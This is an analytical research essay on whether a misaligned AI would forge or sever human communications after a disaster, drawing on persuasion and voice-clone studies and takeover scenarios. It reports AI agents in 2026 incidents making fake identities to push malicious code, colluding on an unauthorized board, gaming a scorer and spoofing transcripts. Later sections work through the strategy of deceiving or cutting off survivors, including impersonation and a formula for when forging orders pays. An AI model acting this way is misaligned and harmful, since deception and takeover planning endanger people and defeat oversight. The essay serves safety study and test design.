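*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

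| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Points by which the AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had three weeks to prepare and could win £1,000. Their coaching included practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve significantly.

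In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A slow link that carries only short messages might limit an AI similarly. It would still argue about as well as a coached debater, and it might more easily pass for a person, since participants rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale.

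Participants were poor at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that the other party had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of its claims were inaccurate. But the arguments were about national policy, which people can't check by going to look. A survivor who reads that a bridge has collapsed may be able to check in person, though the trip could be dangerous or take more time than he has.

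The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading would matter little if an AI only needed to send people to the wrong place the next day.

These results may overstate what an AI could do to a small group of survivors. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Survivors with two working links would probably use them to talk to people they know, and might ignore a talkative stranger. An AI could try to get around this by impersonating someone they know.

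### Cloned voices

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from recordings of their voice. An AI that had been listening to a radio net would already have such recordings, which could help it corrupt the net later.

In two studies, listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested 304 listeners without telling them that some of the voices might be artificial. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, using the voices of 100 public figures.

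| What listeners heard | Answered "same person": median listener in Barrington and colleagues | Answered "same person": average in Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's figures for matching voices are lower partly because their recordings came from different interviews, and people sound different from one occasion to the next. In both studies the clone was less convincing than a genuine recording, but much more convincing than another person's voice. Still, in Tang and Groh's study, most listeners rejected the clone in 26 percent of the pairs that matched a clone with its source.

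Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to judge whether single clips were real or artificial. The listeners correctly identified 67 percent of the real voices and 61 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, likewise found that clones can sound as real as human voices.

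Listeners did worse in some smaller tests. The 22 participants in Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues' *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard the openings of invented scam calls and classified only 37.5 percent correctly. The experiment used two human and two artificial voices, so its result may depend on those four. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 listeners did worse than chance at detecting entirely synthetic speech.

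Most listeners in these studies did not recognize the speakers, but people in a disaster would often know the person they expected to hear. Familiarity could help them detect a clone, because people notice small differences from a voice they know well. In Kuch, van Lier and colleagues' *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), 65 followers of two social media creators heard an animated character speak in a cloned version of the voice of the creator they knew better. In written comments, some recognized the voice but described how it differed from the original. The clone did not bring followers' trust in the character significantly closer to their trust in the real person. However, the experiment did not test impersonation, because nobody claimed that the character was the creator.

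Familiarity could also make listeners less careful. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, describes an experiment with celebrity voices in which listeners relied on highly subjective judgments as well as the sound. CREST suggests that past experience of a speaker may interfere with an objective decision. The experiment is limited evidence about how people judge the voice of a sister or a neighbor, whose habits of speech they know from years of conversation.

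A bad radio link may not reveal that a voice is cloned. PsyPost reports that listeners understood cloned voices better than the original speakers when there was background noise. Listeners won't necessarily believe a voice because they can understand it, but an AI could make a false message understood when a real speaker might have to repeat himself.

### Doubting the real voice

Forged voices can also make people doubt genuine ones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether audio clips were real or fake, and compares the results with a similar game from 2021. Players recognized 71.2 percent of the fakes, about the same as the earlier 72.9 percent, but accepted only 64.1 percent of the real clips, down from 72.7 percent.

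Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of recorded speech in general. The two games used different collections of recordings, which could explain part of the change. The players were also looking for fakes, and about half the clips were fake, so they had more reason to be suspicious than someone answering a normal call. Even so, the result makes the overly suspicious group in the earlier meeting example more plausible.

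Practice helped the players a little. They were right 67 percent of the time in their first five rounds, and those who played more than 15 rounds reached 71 percent. Players learned the correct answer after every clip, which a survivor on a radio would rarely do. In another experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training did not improve listeners' accuracy, although their brains began to respond differently to the fakes. Müller and Choong's software detector was right 94.5 percent of the time, but it would help only people who had a working copy, and such detectors often fail on speech from systems they were not trained on.

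In all of these tests of cloned voices, people listened to recordings and could not reply. A person on a radio can ask a question that only the real speaker should be able to answer, much as SOE could have insisted on its agents' security checks. An AI that had listened for months might know the answer, while one that had just gained access probably would not. But asking takes time, and frightened people may not think of it.

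### Changing a message on its way

An AI that controlled a link between two people could let them keep talking while changing what each one received. The messages would arrive from the expected person at the expected time and would be mostly true, and the AI would not have to introduce itself or invent a reason for calling.

Some systems already alter messages between people in order to help them. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) sorts such systems by how much they change a message and how much they do without the sender's supervision. Its examples include an experiment that altered people's facial expressions in video calls without notifying them. Software that ranks high on both measures rewrites messages extensively on its own, which is technically close to what an interceptor would do. But a helpful system succeeds when the two people understand each other better,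 so its results are weak evidence of how soon they would notice a hostile change.

Changing a meeting place may take only one word, so the ability to write 300 words at once would be of little use to an AI intercepting messages. It would have to keep what each side reads consistent. Suppose Anna writes "meet at the school" and the AI changes "school" to "mill." If Ben replies that the mill is too far, the AI has to change his reply too, and remember the substitution for as long as they keep talking. Anna and Ben would discover the change if they compared notes through any channel the AI did not control. With many channels they might do so by accident, but with only one or two they might not find out until they failed to meet.

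### The agent that invented supporters

The clearest case of an AI deceiving people without instructions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, in which agents using seven different models were supposed to attack a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, they took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35.

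In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent other people messages and files meant to get them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but wrote that several attempts came close to succeeding.

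Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it did so to try to finish the exercise. This is evidence that a model may use deception as a means to another goal. It is weak evidence of a preference for corrupting communications over cutting them, because the agent needed a person to approve its code, and cutting the maintainer off from the internet would have made approval impossible. Giskes's captured radios were likewise useful only while London kept answering.

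The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, mistaken instructions led an agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going outside it, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, so the public account rests largely on AISI's own reports. AISI plans an independent review.

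The maintainer could read the code and had no urgent need to accept it, but people in a disaster might lack both advantages. Someone who hears that the water downstream is poisoned can't examine the warning in the same way, and may fall ill if he ignores it and it is true. Small groups do have a different protection, because twenty neighbors would notice five new members who all supported the same plan, whereas strangers with new accounts are normal on a public software site.

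### Agents that used a network of their own

The second incident is evidence about whether an AI would itself need communications. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. They found a way to cheat on the tasks within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

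The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, or nearly 60 per agent, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In AISI's exercise, too, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

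An AI made up of many cooperating agents may therefore depend on a network, and cutting that network would hurt it. AISI's agents exchanged help on GitHub, a site where people share and discuss software, so the agents and people were using the same service. The agents in both incidents had a common puzzle to solve and were working in data centers with plenty of spare capacity. After a disaster, though, an AI might have its own cables or satellite links while people relied on a few radios. It could then cut the radios and lose only the information it got by listening to them. A single AI running on one site might not need an outside network at all.

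noze also reports that 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. If so, agents had corrupted a record that people were relying on to find out what had happened. The people checking that record were professional investigators who had six days on site at OpenAI. A group of survivors with one doubtful message log would have neither the time nor anything to compare it with.

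### What a direct test would measure

None of these experiments or incidents gave a model a choice between corrupting a group's channels and cutting them. A direct test could use a game in which five people in separate rooms have to find supplies, agree on a meeting place and get there before a deadline. They would have a few channels, and an AI adversary could listen to them, alter messages or shut them off. Each group would play under one of four conditions:

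- The AI does nothing.
- The AI may only cut channels.
- The AI may listen and corrupt messages, but may not cut channels.
- The AI may do any of these things, or leave the group alone.

The first three conditions measure how much the AI can harm the group with each attack, which helps explain its choice in the fourth. Suppose 80 percent of groups succeed when left alone, 40 percent when the AI can only cut communications, and 30 percent when it can only corrupt them. If the AI mostly cuts when it is free to choose, even though corrupting is more effective, it may have misjudged which attack works better, or its choice may depend on something besides the group's failure, such as effort or the risk of discovery. With only the fourth condition, researchers could not tell a model that prefers cutting from one that is bad at forging messages.

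These numbers are invented, but they give an idea of the scale. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 40 percent at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 350 groups, or 1,750 people, in each condition. Two conditions would take about 3,500 people, roughly half as many as Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. Simulated players would be cheaper, but the test would then measure how AI models respond to suspicious messages, and real people might trust or panic differently.

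Telling a model to sabotage the group would show which method it judges most effective, but not whether it would interfere without being told to. To test that, the researchers would have to give it a goal that the group's success threatened and leave the choice of action open. They would also need to vary the wording, since "disable the link" and "pause the link" might lead to different choices, and to check whether the model had identified the scenario as a test.

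The game would also have to vary the conditions the choice depends on, such as whether the players have a fallback the AI can't reach. The game's length matters too, because ten minutes is too short for players to build the kind of trust that made GARBO's reports believable.

Even a well-designed game would leave serious doubt about how a misaligned AI would behave, because developers train current models to avoid lying to people. That training might lead a model to cut the channels when it would otherwise have forged messages. A misaligned AI might have lost this reluctance to lie, or never had it.

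## Whether a misaligned AI would corrupt or cut human channels

Several writers have imagined how AI systems could take power from people, and some describe what would happen to human communications. Their scenarios are arguments about what such a system could do and why, not evidence of what one would do. RAND, an American research organization, has studied the possibility of people cutting the networks themselves to stop an AI.

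### What the scenarios describe

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is the scenario that covers communications in the most detail. In it, companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI systems they no longer understand, and judge those systems by measurable results. In an early war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it "as long as they could corrupt the communications out of the city" to make everything look fine. People respond by checking satellites and other indicators, and by installing so many cameras that if someone tampers with the link to one, a hundred others will show it.

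These checks work for a while, until machines build most of the sensors and the communications system and people can no longer tell whether either is reliable. The AI systems then corrupt some sensors and destroy others, disrupt communications, seize data centers, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The AIs in this story want the reports to look good because people trained them to produce good reports. Other misaligned AIs might lack this reason to corrupt communications. Christiano also considers an AI that has some unrelated goal and behaves well only until it has enough power. He writes that this AI would not need to corrupt the sensors and would only have to stop people from fixing the problem. Cutting people off from each other might be enough. He did not present the main story as his forecast, since it assumes a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected.

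*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs no more capable than skilled people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. It leaves aside whether they would want to. At first they would have to hide their hostility, because people could attack or shut down the few sites housing most of the servers. They might create "fakery" that made them appear to be doing their jobs while they recruited human allies and acquired their own servers. Later they might infiltrate computers worldwide "to the point where they can disable or control most others' equipment". Disabling equipment would cut communications and controlling it would let the AIs corrupt them, but Karnofsky does not say which they would prefer.

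The forum post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) is named after the Stuxnet worm, which showed Iranian technicians false readings. It describes a hypothetical AI that similarly deceives the experts who monitor an automated economy, then kills people with drones or a virus. A reader living in China, where a national firewall blocks many websites, commented that an AI would only have to "reduce and then remove our access to information and communication". Another reader replied that the AI would then be unlikely to leave the scattered survivors alone for long. A third imagined an AI that encouraged people to stay at home, killed them one by one and kept sending messages in their names.

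*AI 2027* (2025) is a longer scenario that aims for predictive accuracy, though it is presented as only one of many possible futures. In one of its two endings, AI has captured political institutions, and people trust it more each week that it doesn't betray them. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that infect almost everyone unnoticed, then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. The AI relies on deception until the attack, which leaves hardly anyone whose communications it would need to cut.

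Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a slower catastrophe in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The story features an AI called Sable and a global pandemic that comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note on a video version. Survivors would have time between waves to compare what they knew, so their ability to communicate would matter much more.

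Most of these writers expect an AI to deceive people while it is weak and use force openly once it is strong. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because they influenced one another. Karnofsky refers readers to an earlier essay by Christiano, and *Stuxnet, not Skynet* explicitly borrows from Christiano's scenarios. Deception is also a convenient way to explain why people didn't stop the AI in time, which any such writer has to do.

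### When people cut the network

People might cut the network before the AI does. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers how the United States might respond to a hostile AI that had spread around the world. One option is to shut down the global internet so that the AI could not copy itself further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer concludes that this would be extremely hard without other countries' help and would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied, and organize that work without the internet.

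An internet shutdown could hurt people more than it hurts the AI. People rely on the internet for public safety, finance and much else, while a capable AI might find routes that people could not use. Some satellite and private connections would probably survive.

Vermeer also considers detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics over a wide area. He argues that this would make sense only if it harmed the AI more than people's ability to keep fighting it. An AI with shielded equipment or backups might recover, while people would have crippled the communications and power they needed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike unless Washington had warned them, which would require a working channel they trust.

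RAND has also asked officials and analysts how they would respond to uncontrolled AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

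All four groups wanted to shut down selected machines and infrastructure, though they doubted the government could. Their plans also depended on working with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Participants in one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they would need a separate channel they could trust. RAND's researchers wrote the AI's part, so the exercise is evidence of what people might do in such a crisis but not of what an AI would do.

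An AI that spreads over the internet has a reason not to alarm people so much that they shut the internet down. Once they do, the AI no longer has that reason, and people have fewer channels left for it to attack.

### The case for corrupting

An AI that uses the same network as its opponents would hurt itself by cutting that network. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other, and the agents in the July 2026 incidents used online services to exchange help. But an AI might be able to cut people off while keeping its own connections. Vermeer fears that a shutdown would do something close to this by accident. An AI on rented servers has the most need to preserve a shared network, while one with its own cables or satellites has much less.

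A shortage of labor would also limit deception less for an AI than it did for MI5. Karnofsky assumes that training an AI developed around 2036 requires 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy requires 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. These assumptions are rough, but even a small fraction of those copies could be enough to assign one to deceive each survivor.

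However, more copies would not supply missing facts. In Lisbon, Juan Pujol could invent convoys but could not find out about real ones. An AI with no camera near a village may not know whether the bridge there is still standing, and a false report could reveal the deception to anyone who had crossed it that morning. More forged messages would also give people more chances to notice a contradiction.

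Listening would help an AI find the people who are organizing against it, because they have to tell each other who is in charge, where to meet and what they still need. If the AI cut their channels, it would have to learn this some other way, as the Syrian government apparently had to in areas without internet access. An AI with enough drones and cameras might manage without intercepted messages, and careful people would avoid transmitting their most important plans. Listening to rumors and requests for medicine may still be worthwhile because it takes so few resources. The more serious drawback of leaving a channel open is that people can use it to organize.

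Another reason to avoid cutting channels is that people notice an outage. Karnofsky's AIs have to stay hidden because their opponents could still destroy them, so a sudden worldwide blackout would be a serious mistake. This argument is weaker once people know the AI is hostile, or after a disaster, when they might blame a failed radio on a flat battery.

An AI might also use false messages to shift the blame. The RAND participants wanted to prepare for conflict if China had launched the cyberattack, but to cooperate closely with China if a rogue AI had done it, and they thought the two responses were incompatible. An AI that convinced each government that the other was responsible could turn its opponents against each other more reliably than by cutting their communications. But the participants also struggled to respond when they did not know who was responsible. An AI could leave governments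 in that position by cutting the channels they needed to find out, without the risk that someone would discover a forgery.

The AI may also need living people. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that the hard part of replacing humanity would be automating the economy, not killing people. Until it had automated the economy, an AI would need workers to run power stations and repair machines, and those workers would need instructions and food. It might therefore keep their communications working and control what they learned. Or it could give useful people their own lines and cut off everyone else, much as Iran has given some officials and journalists unfiltered phone lines.

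### The case for cutting

An AI far stronger than its opponents might have little to learn from them. One commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* compared people resisting intelligent machines to clever deer trying to fight humanity. An AI that saw people this way would not need to follow their discussions. But people can do much more damage than deer, and if even one group could reach an important data center, the AI would have good reason to find out which group it was.

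People who know their opponent is an AI are also likely to expect forgeries. As in the meeting example, corrupting the channel then does more harm than cutting it only if they underestimate how often the messages are false. That is quite possible, because few groups could measure the rate. But if suspicion leads people to check messages, as it may, forging them would achieve little more than blocking them.

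A single true message, perhaps only a place and a date, may be enough for people to coordinate, and an AI that left the channel open would risk letting that message through. But the recipients would also have to believe it. When two agents escaped and exposed the Englandspiel, the British locked them up. Cutting the radio would not stop a courier, and after weeks of silence people might readily believe whatever news he brought.

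Corrupting a channel and cutting it both work less well when people can meet in person. Neighbors can compare messages and discover that some are false, and they can make plans without using any channel. These meetings hinder an AI that forges messages more than one that has cut the channel, because people who discover one forgery may stop believing the rest. People who live several days' travel apart cannot compare messages so easily.

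Finally, there may be too little time for deception to work. MI5 spent years building the Germans' trust in its agents before sending the false reports about Normandy. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker who expects the conflict to end before his next chance to act gives future gains zero weight, so he does best to use his access now, whatever the stakes, rather than preserve it for later. The AI might, however, have done its deceiving long before the attack. In *AI 2027*, it has had years to gain people's trust. An AI without such preparation might find that cutting human channels is the only effective option in the first few hours.

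### How far the human precedent carries over

The historical cases are relevant to a misaligned AI because it would face some of the same problems as an army. Cutting a channel would prevent either from exploiting it, and both would have to guess whether their opponents believed what they heard.

Other reasons for leaving a network running apply mainly to states. American officials were reluctant to cut off Syria's internet because civilians and aid workers also used it. French saboteurs spared some telephone exchanges because the Allies would need them after the landings. A misaligned AI might not care about civilians, international law or whether human telephones work after the war. It might also have no agency like the CIA arguing to keep an intelligence source open. Without these reasons for restraint, it could cut communications sooner than a government would.

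But an AI might also escape many of the limits on deception. Intelligence services have been short of skilled staff and translators, and they could not impersonate thousands of people at once. Many wartime commanders who jammed a radio net could not have sent its users convincing orders, so their choices are weak evidence of what an AI would do if it could send such orders. Commanders also often left networks running that they could not reach, while an AI that controlled the equipment might be able to cut them easily.

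It is also unclear how an AI would judge the risk of waiting. With no soldiers in danger, it might lose little by letting a few hungry settlements communicate for another month, which favors listening. But if those settlements could damage its power supply, it might be less willing to wait than a general who expected casualties. Armies' general preference for one method is therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to look at cases in which the attacker had a similar need for information, similar access and a similar amount of time.

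### When few channels survive

If the internet were gone, through attack or because people shut it down, survivors might still have amateur radio, which hobbyists use to talk over long distances with their own equipment. They might also have local networks that work without the internet, such as wireless links between nearby buildings, or they might send couriers on foot, by bicycle or by car.

These channels have different weaknesses. Many stations can hear the same amateur radio broadcast, so one forged message could reach a whole region, but so could a reply from someone who knew it was false. Transmitting also reveals the operator's position. A local network may be hard for a distant AI to enter, but it covers a small area and needs electricity. To corrupt a courier's message, the AI would have to forge a letter or get help from the courier or someone he trusts, and the people he meets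 can question him. Stopping him on the road might be easier, if the AI could spot him among other travelers.

People with few channels left may act on a radio message they would once have checked online, because they trust the operator or have nothing better to go on. They are also unlikely to give up their only radio after discovering one forgery. Each forgery is therefore more useful to the AI, and the AI loses less if it is caught.

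Corrupting channels can take fewer attacks than cutting them, but this advantage disappears when few channels remain. In the earlier example of five independent paths, an adversary had to corrupt three relays to deceive the receiver, but had to cut all five paths to silence the sender, because the receiver would act on a single copy if only one arrived. With three paths, it has to corrupt two or cut three. With one or two, it has to attack every path either way. Cutting also takes less skill, so it becomes relatively more attractive as channels disappear.

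However, the AI would need to stop a channel more than once if people could repair it. Kyivstar restored its services within about eight days, helped by a functioning economy. Survivors might take longer to replace a powerful radio station, but they could probably send another courier the next morning.

The distance a channel covers also matters. Forty people in one village can meet in the street, so cutting their local network may only inconvenience them. If the AI is mainly concerned that many villages might act together, it could cut the long-distance links and keep listening to the local ones. Each village could still run its own affairs, but might not know whether the others were ready to act or even alive.

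### Exploiting first and cutting later

The AI could change methods during the conflict. It could listen from the beginning, occasionally send a false message, and cut the channels when people were about to act. It would then keep its source of information until people most needed to communicate. Israel reportedly did something similar before and during the airstrike on Khamenei.

That moment is hard to recognize. The British read messages about Moonlight Sonata but did not realize that the target was Coventry, and an AI could misread a plan that people had discussed in private jokes or partly in person. If it waited too long, everyone might already know what to do. They could even have agreed to start if the radio went silent, and then the cut would trigger the action it was meant to prevent.

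Waiting also gives people time to become stronger. Each month of conversation may help them find more members, food and equipment. They might discover that the AI was listening and move to couriers, or they might cut the network themselves. The AI therefore has to weigh what it learns against what people are building, and it could misjudge either.

At the decisive moment, the AI could send a false order instead of cutting the channel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's plan would fail 70 percent of the time if the AI cut the channel. If they believed a false order, it would always fail. If they rejected the order, it would fail only 20 percent of the time, because the forgery would have warned them. With b as the probability that they believe it, the false order is the better choice when

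b + 0.2(1−b) > 0.7,

or when b is above 0.625. An AI that doubted its ability to impersonate the group's leader should therefore cut.

The AI has more reason to try deception if it can still cut the channel after people reject the false order, because a failed lie then sets it back less. If this late cut would make the plan fail 60 percent of the time, the AI should try the false order whenever b is above 0.25. People could reduce this advantage by agreeing beforehand how to confirm a change of plan and what to do if they lost contact. The AI would have to learn about those arrangements, which gives it another reason to listen early.

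### Conditions that favor each choice

The conditions below can conflict. An AI that wanted information from people but had only an hour before they attacked would probably have to cut the channel and give up the information. With more time, it could keep listening and cut the channel later. Even an urgent cut can be pointless if people can quickly switch to a fallback channel. An AI that depended on living workers might have to tolerate risks that it would otherwise end by cutting everyone off.

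| Condition | Favors listening or corrupting when | Favors cutting when |
|---|---|---|
| Need for information | The AI cannot otherwise find people or learn their plans | It already knows enough, or people keep their plans off the channel |
| Shared infrastructure | The AI or its human helpers depend on the same links | It has separate links, or can disconnect people without harming itself |
| Users' suspicion | People underestimate how many messages are false and cannot check them | People expect forgeries and can detect them |
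| Fallback channels | A cut would push people onto a channel the AI cannot reach | People have no fallback, or only one that the AI can read |
| Time | The contest will last long enough for trust and intelligence to pay off | People are about to act, or the AI's own attack will be over quickly |
| Need for living people | The AI depends on many people's work or cooperation | It can do without people, or has separate lines to those it needs |
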